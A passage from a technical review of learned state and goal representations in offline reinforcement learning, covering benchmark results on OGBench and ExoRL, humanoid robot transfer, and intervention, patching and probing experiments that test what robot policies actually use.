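| VIB (trained with the policy or value function, with a penalty on information) | 35 | 3 | 12 |
| VIP (straight-line distances) | 9 | 30 | 14 |
| TRA (contrastive learning) | 15 | 28 | 23 |
| BYOL-γ (latent prediction) | 19 | 30 | 22 |

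With implicit value learning, a relative of implicit Q-learning, the dual code raised the average score from 34 with the raw state to 41. VIP, TRA and BYOL-γ scored only 9, 15 and 19, so a learned goal code can perform far worse than the raw state. The ranking also depends on the learner, since TRA tied with the dual code under imitation.

Almost all of the dual code's gain under implicit value learning came from three of the 13 tasks. Success rose from 52 to 89 per cent with one cube, from 35 to 60 with two cubes, and from 46 to 72 in the drawer-and-window scene. On the other ten tasks, gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The largest loss was in the ant ball-dribbling task, where success fell from 47 to 31 per cent.

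The other training losses may still be useful despite their low scores, because Park and colleagues used every code only for goals, whereas Lawson and colleagues had designed BYOL-γ for current states as well. VIP's use of straight-line distances doesn't explain its low score, since the average fell only from 42 to 38 when Park and colleagues replaced the inner product in their own method with a straight-line distance. The way a method learns the distances probably matters more. Exact distances also helped in a small button puzzle where the researchers could compute them.

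The results with images were mixed. The dual code raised the success rate in two ant mazes, from 66 to 78 per cent and from 26 to 40. It made little difference on three manipulation tasks. On two button puzzles, success fell from 22 and 65 per cent to 0, and every other learned code also scored 0. The raw goal averaged 38 over all seven image tasks, and the dual code averaged 30. The abstract's statement that dual codes consistently improve performance across all 20 tasks is therefore too strong.

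Park and colleagues attribute the failure to "late fusion", which means processing the current and goal images separately. This also made an ordinary policy fail. Solving a button puzzle depends on knowing which buttons still have the wrong colour, which is easy to see when the two images are overlaid. The researchers suggest giving the goal encoder the current state as well, but they have not tried it.

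Late fusion also lowers performance outside puzzles. Lawson and colleagues trained an ordinary imitation policy from images on two ant mazes and the drawer-and-window scene. Its success rate averaged 34 per cent with stacked images and 17 per cent with separate encoders.

Self-supervised encoders can handle puzzle images in other settings. *MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) trained an encoder offline by latent prediction, reward prediction and imitation. Its policies solved the smaller visual puzzle in 95 per cent of attempts and the larger one in 46 per cent. These scores are not comparable with those above, because each policy learned from rewards for one fixed goal and never had to compare two images. The puzzle is still hard with a fixed goal, since the best of the seven other methods reached only 22 per cent on the smaller one. MAC-v2 estimates values by simulating more than 100 steps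 ahead, which may account for much of the gain.

The goals in these tests come from the same simulated scenes as the data, which agents collected by wandering widely or handling objects at random. Most of the goals therefore probably resemble recorded states, and the tests are new mainly in how they pair starts with goals.

### New rewards

Bagatella and colleagues compared TD-JEPA with seven other zero-shot systems on 65 tasks from ExoRL and OGBench. The table gives the average scores for five of these eight systems. RLDP is the regularised latent-prediction method of Jajoo and colleagues, and HILP bases its codes on temporal distances.

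| Method | ExoRL, images (return) | ExoRL, states (return) | OGBench, images (% success) | OGBench, states (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-JEPA | 629 | 661 | 41.3 | 38.0 |
| Forward-backward | 456 | 648 | 39.9 | 39.0 |
| BYOL-γ | 582 | 645 | 41.6 | 30.4 |
| RLDP | 526 | 610 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| HILP | 391 | 620 | 32.6 | 38.0 |

TD-JEPA clearly leads on image-based control, where it beat the forward-backward method on all four ExoRL bodies. However, 60 per cent of the gap comes from the two-legged walker, on which TD-JEPA's return was 739 and the forward-backward method's was 324. On the other three suites, TD-JEPA matches or nearly matches the best method. Only the ExoRL tasks fully test generalisation to new rewards, because every OGBench task consists of reaching a goal.

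The near-tie on state-based OGBench hides large differences in both directions:

| OGBench dataset, exact states | TD-JEPA | Forward-backward | HILP | BYOL-γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, noisy wandering | 20 | 52 | 2 | 20 |
| Large ant maze, long trips | 57 | 37 | 53 | 22 |
| One cube | 34 | 50 | 74 | 79 |
| Drawer and window | 38 | 13 | 44 | 14 |

In the engineer's drawer-and-window scene, TD-JEPA succeeds three times as often as the forward-backward method. It is the worst of the four methods at moving a single cube, so the suite average would be a poor guide for either task.

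Bagatella and colleagues gave every method the same architecture and tuned all of them over comparable ranges of settings. HILP and RLDP then had image-based scores 1.3 and 2.4 times as high as their previously published scores on the overlapping tasks. The increase for RLDP is larger than any gap between RLDP and the other methods in the table. If the researchers had copied the published scores, TD-JEPA's lead over RLDP would have looked far larger, mostly because of differences in settings and architecture. A ranking of methods therefore means little unless one team has tuned them all with similar effort, and even then it may hold only for that team's architecture.

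An earlier comparison by Jajoo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested the forward-backward method, a related method called PSM, and their own method, RLDP, on 16 ExoRL tasks with exact states. The average returns were 576, 580 and 586 respectively, compared with 170 for an untrained encoder with random weights. A learned representation clearly helps, but the choice among these three training methods hardly affects the average.

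The choice of method does affect scores on individual tasks. The forward-backward method scored 977 on the walker's flip task, where RLDP scored 493, but RLDP did better on the four-legged robot's jump task, with 733 against 567. Absolute scores also vary between studies. On the simulated cheetah, the forward-backward method averaged 377 in this study and 673 in the study by Bagatella and colleagues.

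These ExoRL results use data from exploring agents, and such data covers many states and actions. To test narrower data, Jajoo and colleagues used six D4RL datasets from partly or fully trained controllers. RLDP had the best average on five of the six. They attribute this to RLDP's encoder, which avoids extrapolation error by predicting only the results of logged actions. The test used each dataset's standard reward, so it measures robustness to narrow data more than generalisation across rewards.

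### New combinations of familiar behaviour

A goal-conditioned imitation policy trains on pairs of states from the same recording. It receives the earlier state as input and the later one as the goal, and learns to copy the action logged at the earlier state. If no single recording leads from the start to the goal, the policy has not trained on that pair, even when two recordings together cover the whole route.

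A suitable representation could close this gap. Suppose one recording leads from A to B and another from B to C. If the encoder gives B and C similar codes, a policy at A with goal C will act as if its goal were B. Once at B, it can follow the second recording to C. Lawson and colleagues therefore wanted codes that reflect which states tend to follow which over long periods.

Their method, BYOL-γ, adds the long-range latent prediction described earlier to the imitation loss:

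L = L_imitation + α L_prediction

One predictor predicts the later code from the current code and action, and a second predicts the current code from the later one. The policy receives the codes of the current state and the goal. Imitation also trains the encoder, which helps to prevent collapse because a constant code would make the total loss high.

The researchers tested it on eight OGBench tasks. In seven of these, the agent moves through a maze or an arena, and the maze recordings span at most four cells, while the test routes are longer. The eighth is the drawer-and-window scene. Average success rates, in per cent, were:

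| Method | Five tasks with exact states | Three tasks with images | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 21 | 34 | 26 |
| Imitation with one-step latent prediction | 23 | 32 | 26 |
| Imitation with contrastive learning (TRA) | 26 | 28 | 27 |
| Imitation with a temporal-difference loss | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| Imitation with BYOL-γ | 33 | 37 | 35 |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 21 | 30 | 25 |

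BYOL-γ raised success from 3 to 19 per cent in a large ant maze and from 29 to 51 per cent in a medium humanoid maze. One-step prediction gave almost no benefit on average, so the gains came from predicting further ahead. Removing the backward predictor, or removing the action from the forward predictor, did not change the average.

BYOL-γ raised the success rate on image tasks only from 34 to 37 per cent, but the plain imitation policy it was compared with had the advantage of stacked images. BYOL-γ more than doubled the 17 per cent scored by an imitation policy with separate encoders. Its training loss thus slightly more than made up for the performance lost to late fusion.

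The researchers tried four values of α for each method with an added loss and reported the best one for each environment. This favours those methods over plain imitation, which has no α to tune. It could explain a difference of a few points, but is unlikely to explain the larger one in the humanoid maze.

In theory, only the temporal-difference loss learns routes that combine recordings. It did best in the two ant mazes with exact states, scoring 64 and 23 per cent, compared with 58 and 19 per cent for BYOL-γ. BYOL-γ usually did better in the humanoid mazes and with images, which Lawson and colleagues attribute to its simpler training.

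Lawson and colleagues also trained a full forward-backward system, which averaged 17 per cent on the five state-based tasks. Bagatella and colleagues got 70 and 50 per cent from the forward-backward method on two ant mazes with short recordings. Those two scores add up to 120, compared with about 85 for all five of Lawson and colleagues' tasks, which is another sign of how much results depend on the implementation.

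Stitching remains limited with every method. When Lawson and colleagues moved the goal progressively further away, every method's success rate dropped once the route was longer than the recordings, though BYOL-γ's dropped most slowly. In the largest maze, no method reached the distant goals. HIQL, a hierarchical offline method in which one policy sets nearby subgoals for another, averaged 63 per cent on seven of the eight tasks. On the same tasks, BYOL-γ averaged 37 per cent, and 45 per cent when a hierarchy was added. Dividing the route into subgoals therefore seems to help more than a better representation alone, and the two can be combined.

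### Noisy and altered observations

In theory, dual goal codes are unaffected by noise in the goal. Park and colleagues checked this by adding Gaussian noise to the goals at test time in three environments. Success fell less with the dual code than with the raw goal. This is a mild test because the noise affected only the goal, not the current state given to the policy.

For larger visual changes, the best available evidence comes from online learning with encoders pretrained on general images. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) replaced the image encoder of DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, with two pretrained vision models, DINOv2 and CLIP. They compared these with an encoder trained from scratch. The tasks were picking up objects from a table and driving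 along a motorway.

The researchers distinguished easy changes from hard ones. In the easy test at the table, the objects and positions were new, but the agent had seen similar variation in training. The hard test also changed the table from light wood to dark wood, although the table had never varied in training. In the driving task, the agent trained in bright weather and was then tested in fog, rain or darkness.

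Under the severe changes, agents with pretrained encoders did much better than those trained from scratch. Fine-tuning only the last quarter of the encoder's layers gave the best average performance under the most extreme changes. By contrast, an earlier study with the same algorithm found that pretrained encoders generalised worse than encoders trained from scratch. However, that study froze the encoders, trained the agents on 80 per cent of the variations and tested them on the rest. Pretraining may therefore help mainly when a kind of change is entirely missing from the training data.

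This complicates the earlier advice to pretrain a frozen encoder on data close to the task. If every recording shows the same light-coloured table, the encoder can't learn from the log what a dark table looks like, whereas general images contain many kinds of surface. Jones and colleagues used only three training runs per configuration and did not test offline learning, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a fixed log.

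### Humanoid robots

Most of the evidence from physical robots involves humanoids that use forward-backward representations. An operator can give these robots a motion to copy, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise. The backward network turns any of these into a task vector, which a single policy uses to perform the task.

*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined such a system with a depth camera. The backward network receives information about the robot's body but not the ground, so "walk forwards" has the same task vector on stairs as on a flat floor. The policy receives the depth images and adapts the robot's steps. In simulation, the researchers disturbed the robot while it copied 994 motions that were not in its training data, on seven kinds of terrain. P-BFM recovered in 61 per cent of trials. UFO, an earlier forward-backward controller without a camera, recovered in 17 per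 cent, and PMT, a controller that imitates reference motions adapted to the terrain, in 0.5 per cent.

Much of this lead comes from the explicit heading and speed commands that P-BFM receives alongside the task vector, rather than from the representation. The robot counts as recovered only if it returns to nearly the intended heading and speed. P-BFM's recovery rate fell to 40 per cent without the heading command and to 43 per cent without the speed command. Wang and colleagues added the commands because, with the task vector alone, the robot kept the style of a movement but could drift off course or step on the spot.

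They then ran the policy on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, without further training. The robot climbed stairs under remote control, got up after a fall and stepped over a block when someone kicked it. These are demonstrations without success rates, so they show that transfer to a real robot is possible, but not how reliable it is.

In *CROSSBFM*, Do, Phuong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a task vector can work on a different robot body. They started from BFM-Zero, a forward-backward model for the G1 humanoid, and froze its backward network. They converted the same human motions into movements for several robots and trained one encoder to give matching moments the same task vector. They then trained new policies to follow these vectors on three other humanoids. When they left one robot out of the encoder's training, tracking on that robot reached up to 89 per cent of the performance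 on robots included in that training.

Do and colleagues also note that training a separate model for each robot produces unrelated task spaces, in which the same coordinates stand for different behaviours. This fits the earlier argument that the training losses don't fix the coordinates. An engineer who has learned to interpret one robot's task vectors can't assume that the interpretation holds for another robot unless the two models share an encoder like this one.

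Little of this humanoid work is offline reinforcement learning. The table also includes a test by Jajoo and colleagues, in which RLDP was competitive with other representations on 45 simulated humanoid tasks.

| Study | Learned from fixed recordings | Learned by interaction in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Jajoo and colleagues | The representation, from 5 million transitions | The policy, over 20 million steps |
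| Wang and colleagues | No separate stage, but 40 recorded motions served as examples | The representation and the policy, over 192 million steps |
| Do and colleagues | The shared encoder, from converted human motions | The original model, in over 100 GPU-hours, and the new policies, in about 10 |

The 5 million transitions in the first row came from an agent that was learning online. In all three studies, the policy could correct its value estimates by trial and error, which an offline learner cannot do. The humanoid results are good evidence that one representation can serve many tasks on a real robot, but they are not evidence that a policy trained only on logged data would work there.

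### Changes that the benchmarks leave out

The offline comparisons all train and test in the same simulator, with the same physics. None tests a policy with a heavier cube, a sticking drawer or a worn motor, although a real arm would meet such changes within months. Designers also choose the rewards, and most rewards describe simple aims such as standing, running or reaching a corner. The comparisons may therefore include hardly any rewards that a short code cannot express.

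A test can also miss a flaw by varying something unrelated to it. Making the table dark, adding noise to the goal or moving the cube would not reveal that the arm ignores the drawer's lock.

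## Experiments that alter the representation to see what the policy uses

A higher benchmark score does not show why a representation helped. In OGBench's large ant maze, Park and colleagues raised the success rate from 16 to 28 per cent by giving the policy dual goal codes, which describe a goal by its distances from other states. The policy may have used those distances to navigate. But the codes also replaced the raw goal's 29 numbers, most of which describe the ant's body, with 256 new ones, and any code that made goals easier to tell apart might have helped just as much.

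Researchers can test whether a policy uses the distances in the representation by damaging them and leaving everything else unchanged. Training a new policy on the damaged representation shows whether a policy needs the distances to do well, while damaging the representation inside a finished policy shows whether that policy relies on them. The results can differ because a new policy can adapt to what is missing, as *EWAM* (2026) notes about robot policies trained with parts of their input masked.

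### Exact distances in place of learned ones

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained new policies in OGBench mazes, where distances can be calculated. They drew landmark states at random from the dataset, 256 for the ant and the humanoid and 64 for the moving point, and found the shortest route from each landmark to every cell of the maze. A goal's exact code is the list of its distances from the landmarks. The distances are measured in maze cells, so they are exact for the map but leave out the time an ant needs to turn round.

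The researchers gave this code to two of the learning algorithms that Park and colleagues had used, implicit value learning and contrastive reinforcement learning, and kept the networks, losses and length of training the same.

To measure how much a code says about distance, they decode it:

d̂(*s*, *g*) = minᵢ [ *d*(*a*ᵢ, *s*) + φᵢ(*g*) ]

Here *d*(*a*ᵢ, *s*) is the true distance between landmark *a*ᵢ and the state, and φᵢ(*g*) is the goal code's entry for that landmark. Suppose two landmarks lie 2 and 6 steps from the state, and the goal's code is (7, 1). The route through the first landmark takes 2 + 7 = 9 steps and the route through the second takes 6 + 1 = 7, so the decoded distance is min(9, 7) = 7. If noise changes the code to (3, 1), the decoded distance drops to 5.

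A code's quality is the rank correlation between decoded and true distances over many pairs of states and goals. It is 1 if the code ranks every distance correctly, about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if the ranking is reversed. The measure needs no training, unlike a probe, which in a maze can learn to compute distances from any code that identifies the goal.

The researchers then added random noise of increasing size to the exact codes. In one series they added it to all the distances, and in the other only to the farthest quarter. They drew the noise once for each series and size, so each goal kept the same wrong code throughout training.

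### Better goal codes barely changed success

Sakib and colleagues compared exact and learned codes in nine combinations of maze and learner and found no statistically distinguishable difference in six. Exact codes did 6 points better in a humanoid maze and 20 points better in a point maze, but 8 points worse in that point maze with the other learner. With implicit value learning, success across the five mazes averaged 48 per cent with exact codes and 51 per cent with learned ones.

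Corrupting the codes also had little effect. In the large ant maze, average success stayed within 7.6 points of the result with uncorrupted codes for all 16 combinations of learner and noise. The strongest noise on far distances left the ranking of nearby goals almost perfect but partly reversed the ranking of distant goals, with a correlation of −0.41. Under this noise, success fell by 6.4 points with one learner and 5.1 with the other, and neither drop was distinguishable from zero.

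These results rule out a large effect better than a small one, because several confidence intervals extend beyond the five-point tolerance the researchers had set. The one exception is the large point maze with contrastive reinforcement learning, where success was 43 per cent with exact codes and between 15 and 32 per cent with corrupted ones. Sakib and colleagues draw no conclusion from this difference, because each corrupted setting had only two training runs and the runs with exact codes varied widely.

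The most severe test removed distance altogether. The researchers gave each maze cell a list of random numbers, which identifies the goal's cell but says nothing about where it is. The quality of this code was 0.004. In the large ant maze with implicit value learning, it did as well as the others:

| Input to the policy | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw goal | 15.7 |
| Learned goal code | 32.2 |
| Exact goal code | 30.0 |
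| Random goal code | 31.9 |
| Exact code for the agent's state | 64.7 |
| Random code for the agent's state | 71.5 |
| Raw goal, with position features for the agent | 71.0 |
| Learned goal code, with position features for the agent | 83.9 |

The learned code and the random code both double the success rate compared with the raw goal. The gain that Park and colleagues measured in this maze is therefore real, but it is not evidence that the policy uses distances, because giving each goal a distinct label is enough to produce it.

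### The agent's own position mattered more

In the experiments in the lower half of the table, the researchers changed the description of the agent's current state. When they added the same random code to the state, with the same numbers for each cell, success was 39.6 points higher than with the code on the goal side. An exact distance code for the state also helped, but adding strong noise to all its distances raised success by another 20 points. With contrastive reinforcement learning, an exact state code raised the success rate from 81 to 90 per cent.

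These state codes require a map of the maze. As a practical alternative, the researchers computed position features from the agent's coordinates *x* and *y*:

sin(2π(*b*₁*x* + *b*₂*y*)) and cos(2π(*b*₁*x* + *b*₂*y*))

Each pair describes the agent's place on a wave that runs across the maze, and the random numbers *b*₁ and *b*₂ set the wave's direction and length. The policy receives 128 such pairs, known as random Fourier features, in addition to its usual input. The features don't depend on the walls and aren't learned from data. With the learned goal code, adding these features raised success in the large ant maze from 32 to 84 per cent and roughly doubled it in the medium humanoid maze.

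Several simpler explanations failed. Doubling the width of the policy's layers changed nothing, and rescaling the ant's two position coordinates to match the other inputs cut success from 32 to 7 per cent. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the policy had trouble telling positions apart because only two of the 29 numbers describing the ant give its position.

That can't be the whole explanation. Random codes still help a great deal, even though they give neighbouring cells unrelated numbers. But among the position features, long waves, which keep neighbouring places similar, worked best. Waves about eight cells long did better than waves half a cell long in every setting. Sakib and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

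Among policies with position features, success was 12.9 points higher with the learned goal code than with the raw goal. This comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from the distances in the code or from the code being a more distinctive label, because it didn't include a random code.

Exact codes also helped in Park and colleagues' small button puzzle, Lights Out, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. They described each board by its distances from 64 random boards. Policies trained on these codes learned faster and solved more puzzles than policies trained on the raw boards, even though each board had its own code, so the codes added no information. The comparison was with raw boards, although Sakib and colleagues present it as showing that exact codes work better than learned ones. Park and colleagues also used the codes for both the current board and the goal,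 so part of the gain may have come from encoding the current board, as in the mazes.

The maze results may not extend to other tasks. Position features don't help the moving point, whose four input numbers already consist largely of its position. When a robot arm moves several objects, no single pair of coordinates can describe where everything is. Sakib and colleagues did not test images. Dual codes gave their largest gains on cube-moving tasks, where nobody has tried replacing the codes with random numbers.

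### A shortest-path code without shortest-path reasoning

All the policies so far received the state and the goal code as one long list of numbers. Sakib and colleagues also tried cross-attention, which treats each landmark's distance as a separate item and uses the agent's state to set each item's weight. A network built this way could carry out the decoding formula above by giving the most weight to the landmark on the shortest route.

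In the large ant maze, adding cross-attention to both the policy and the value network raised success from 30 to 63 per cent with exact codes, but only from 32 to 36 per cent with learned codes. This qualifies the main finding, because exact codes can be much better than learned ones if the network combines state and goal suitably. Some of the benefit probably comes again from better use of the state, since cross-attention gives the network another way to use the agent's position. When the policy already had a state code, adding cross-attention to the policy raised success by only 9 points, a gain that was not distinguishable from zero.

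The researchers then checked whether the policy was finding shortest routes by recording the attention weights for 4,096 pairs of states and goals in two separately trained policies. The landmark closest to the goal got 2.52 times as much weight as chance would give it in one policy and 1.85 times in the other. The landmark on the shortest route got less, 1.59 and 1.43 times as much as chance. Finding the landmark closest to the goal doesn't require knowing where the agent is, so the extra weight on the shortest-route landmark may not be evidence of route planning.

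In the worked example, the shortest-path rule and the goal-proximity rule both pick the second landmark, because it is on the shorter route and closer to the goal. If the agent is instead 2 steps from the first landmark and 9 from the second, and the goal code stays (7, 1), the route through the first landmark takes 9 steps and the route through the second takes 10. The shortest-path rule then picks the first landmark, while the goal-proximity rule still picks the second. The trained policies behaved more like the goal-proximity rule. The route through their most heavily weighted landmark averaged 9.0 and 11.8 cells, compared with 5.4 for the best landmark and 11.3 for a random one.

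Attention weights show which items a network draws on, not what it does with them, so this evidence is weaker than an intervention on the finished policy would be. It still indicates that the ant probably does not compare routes and take the shortest, even though the goal code contains exact distances and the ant reaches the goal. An engineer could easily infer from those two facts that it does, and might then expect the ant to find a new shortcut as soon as someone updated the distances.

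A different training method can make the distances matter. Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Advantage Fields*, use the goal code to score actions. Moving from *s* to *s′* changes a dual representation's value estimate, ψ(*s*)·φ(*g*), by

φ(*g*)·( ψ(*s′*) − ψ(*s*) )

A second network predicts how each action changes the state code, with the next state's code discounted. The method gives more weight to logged actions whose predicted change points in the direction of φ(*g*). If the goal codes were random, these weights would be meaningless and training would favour the wrong actions. Training therefore uses the code's geometry, but the finished policy is a separate network and may choose its actions in some other way.

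### Interventions inside finished policies

Most recent work on trained policies concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn by imitation on top of a pretrained vision-language network rather than by offline reinforcement learning, but the question of whether information in a pretrained representation affects the policy's actions applies to them too.

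A common technique is activation patching. The researcher runs the policy on two inputs, copies some internal activations from one run into the other, and watches how the movement changes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies it to three such models and measures the effect as

E = (τ_patch − τ₀)·(τ_ref − τ₀) / ‖τ_ref − τ₀‖²

where τ₀ is the original movement, τ_ref is the movement when the instruction names the other object, and τ_patch is the movement after patching. If the gripper would normally reach for an apple, the banana is 20 cm to the left, and patching moves the reach 10 cm to the left, then E = 0.5.

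One of the models, MolmoBot, has 36 connections from its vision-language network to the network that generates movements. Patching a single connection, at layer 24, gave an E above 0.5, and patching three neighbouring ones gave nearly 0.7. Most of the other connections had little effect on their own. Further training confirmed that patching had located information the policy needs. A version trained with only those three connections succeeded in 46.7 per cent of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9 per cent for the full model. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model with just one connection, it succeeded in 44.5 per cent of episodes with layer 24 and 17.8 per cent with layer 12.

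A strong effect can still be hard to interpret. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a robot policy's activations during one task and injected them at every step while it attempted another. With the π0.5 model, the movements followed the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of cases, excluding near ties. Random activations of the same size did not have this effect. In tests on a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

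Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. But they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer network, near the output, where the motor commands may be almost complete. Copying in nearly complete commands would send the arm to the object's old position even if earlier layers had located the object from the camera image. Without injection, the arm did go to the object's new position. The experiment is good evidence about what the late layers contain, but weaker evidence that the policy as a whole ignores where objects are.

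### Information that is present but unused

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the instruction but kept the scene the same. For example, a robot trained to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene might be asked for the barbecue sauce beside it. In simulation, the four policies they tested went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. Yet a linear probe could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the internal activations of the two policies they probed.

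The policies did respond to language. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on one set of tasks from 98 to 12 per cent. Jiang and colleagues point out that robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can infer the task from the scene alone. Similarly, the robot arm learned to ignore the drawer's lock because the drawer was never locked in its labelled episodes.

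π0.5 also appears in the patching study, where a new instruction did redirect its reach. The two studies may disagree because they used differently trained versions of the model. If so, an engineer can't infer what a policy uses from its architecture or its pretrained encoder, and would have to repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning show both outcomes too. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers trained probes to read future moves from the agent's memory, then altered the memory along the directions the probes had found. Most of these changes had little effect on the next move, but changes based on a probe for which way the boxes would move had a strong effect. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free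 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), similar changes made a Sokoban agent form and carry out worse plans. The encoded plan guided behaviour both in this agent and in the experiment with the box probe.

The closest evidence on self-supervised encoders comes from *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). They started from LeWorldModel, the latent-prediction method with a Gaussian regulariser, and chose actions by planning. The planner predicts the code that each candidate action sequence would lead to, then picks the sequence whose code has the smallest Euclidean distance to the goal's code. Its choice therefore depends only on these distances, whatever other information the codes contain.

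The researchers added different losses to the encoder's training and tested the resulting encoders on a task of pushing an object across a flat surface. Among the encoders whose codes had not collapsed, success rates ranged from 49 to 93 per cent, even though probe scores for state, action and goal-directed action differed by at most 0.03.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues measured how closely the planner's ranking of random plans matched the ranking of their real outcomes. An inverse dynamics loss raised this rank correlation from 0.28 to 0.42, and success rose from 49 to 64 per cent. Adding a loss for predicting which action leads towards a goal raised success to 93 per cent, but the correlation barely changed, at 0.41. How well the codes rank random plans therefore explains at most part of the improvement.

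Information that a policy encodes but does not use can sometimes be recovered. *ReRead* (2026) keeps a robot policy frozen and trains an extra module that reads the policy's internal activations and corrects its actions. The module receives no images, so its information about the scene comes through the frozen policy. The researchers tested a real two-armed robot on a task in which similar-looking moments call for different actions, depending on how far the task has progressed. The original policy always failed, and the corrected one succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts.

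## Probes and sparse features as evidence of what policies encode

The correcting module in *ReRead* worked because a frozen policy's activations held information that the policy did not act on. Researchers usually look for such information with two simpler tools, linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder expresses the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and researchers then try to name those features.

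### How a linear probe works

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether a frozen encoder represents the drawer's lock. The test has four steps:

1. Record a few thousand states from many episodes, along with the true state of the lock *y*, which is 1 for locked and 0 for unlocked.
2. Compute the code φ(*s*) of each state without changing the encoder.
3. On most of the episodes, find the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise Σ (*w*·φ(*s*) + *b* − *y*)² + λ‖*w*‖². The last term, called a ridge penalty, keeps the weights small so that the probe does not fit noise.
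4. Use the formula to predict the lock in the remaining episodes.

A common score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores about 0. In the rotated version of the robot arm's code, the probe would have weights of 0.71 and −0.71 and score 1.

### What a high score leaves open

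The test does not involve the policy, so the probe scores 1 even though the policy in that example ignores the lock. The maze policies also often ignored the distances in their goal codes.

A probe can also learn the answer during training instead of finding it in the code. Suppose a maze has 25 cells and each cell's code is a list of 32 random numbers. These 25 lists are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can map them to any 25 values, including the true distances to the exit. A probe trained on every cell will then score perfectly in new episodes through the same maze, although the codes were generated without reference to distance. Sakib and colleagues measured their goal codes with a fixed formula for this reason, citing a critique of probing by Hewitt and Liang (2019).

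Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task, in which the researcher gives each cell a random but fixed label and trains the same probe on those labels. If the probe predicts the random labels as well as it predicts the real distances, its score reflects its capacity. Testing the probe on cells it did not train on would also expose the problem.

A further check is to run the probe on an untrained copy of the encoder. Random weights preserve much of the information in the input, so the probe can score high even there. Only the trained encoder's margin over that score shows what training added.

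A probe that passes these checks still doesn't show that the encoder arranges the quantity along a single direction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a successful probe is compatible with two different representations, and finds that pretrained encoders fit neither where the comparison is clear. For example, if an encoder represents *x* as (*x*, *x*²), a probe can read *x* perfectly from the first number. But raising only that number from 1 to 2 changes the code from (1, 1) to (2, 1), which no real state produces, so the policy's response may be little evidence of how it handles *x* = 2.

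Low probe scores can also mislead, because an encoder can encode more quantities than its code has dimensions, and a linear probe may then miss some of them.

### Probes of reinforcement-learning agents

In 2016, Shelhamer and colleagues examined what Atari agents encode after learning online from reward alone. They froze each agent, attached a decoder to the layer that feeds the policy and value outputs, and trained the decoder on self-supervised tasks. These included inferring the agent's action and spotting a frame swapped in from another moment. In 14 of 18 combinations of game and task, the frozen features reached less than 70 per cent of the score of a network trained entirely for that task. The researchers suggest that training on reward had tuned the features narrowly to the game.

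These relative scores are not adjusted for guessing. On recordings of random play in Pong, a network trained to infer actions was right 35 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing, so guessing would have earned a relative score of nearly half. The researchers also didn't alter the features to test whether the agents used them.

SPIN is a more direct test because it combines self-supervised pretraining with offline reinforcement learning. Landers and colleagues froze its transformer and trained new queries and linear output heads to predict the logged action from the state. Using the simulated dog with 38 joints, they compared a transformer pretrained for 100 rounds with an untrained one.

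| Frozen transformer | Joints predicted correctly | All 38 correct | All 38 correct if joints were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.6% | 0.10% | 0.004% |
| Pretrained | 90.0% | 4.52% | 1.8% |

The last column is the accuracy per joint raised to the power of 38. Landers and colleagues calculated it only for the pretrained transformer. Since 4.52 per cent is more than double 1.8 per cent, they conclude that pretraining taught the transformer how the joints work together.

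The first row weakens that conclusion. By the same calculation, the untrained transformer's exact-match rate is 25 times what independent errors would give, though it has learned nothing about joints. Both excesses could arise because some states are easier than others. Suppose the probe gets 99 per cent of joints right in half of the states and 81 per cent in the other half, with independent errors in each state. Its average is 90 per cent, but it gets all 38 joints right 34 per cent of the time, because the easy states supply nearly all the exact matches. The 45-fold improvement in exact matches is also smaller than the roughly 450-fold improvement that independent errors would give for the same rise in accuracy per joint.

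The rise from 76.6 to 90.0 per cent is firmer evidence that pretraining made the logged actions easier to read. This is unsurprising, though, because masked prediction trains the transformer to fill in logged actions. The test is also more powerful than an ordinary linear probe, because the trainable queries pass through the transformer and can change what it computes.

Landers and colleagues trained SPIN policies on different versions of the whole representation, but they did not alter individual features inside a finished policy. Policies built on an untrained transformer performed poorly. The researchers also trained a simple network without attention to copy the pretrained transformer's output vectors. Policies built on the copy earned an average return of 749, compared with 753 for the original. The benefit therefore lies in those vectors, but the test does not show which information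 in them the policy needs.

### A value-like signal in policies that learned by imitation

Imitation training does not require vision-language-action models to estimate future success. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an estimate can still be recovered from the models' frozen features.

They collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated LIBERO tasks and gave every frame a target. In a failed attempt, all frames got 0. In a successful attempt of T steps, frame *t* got

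*v* = 0.99^(T − 1 − *t*)

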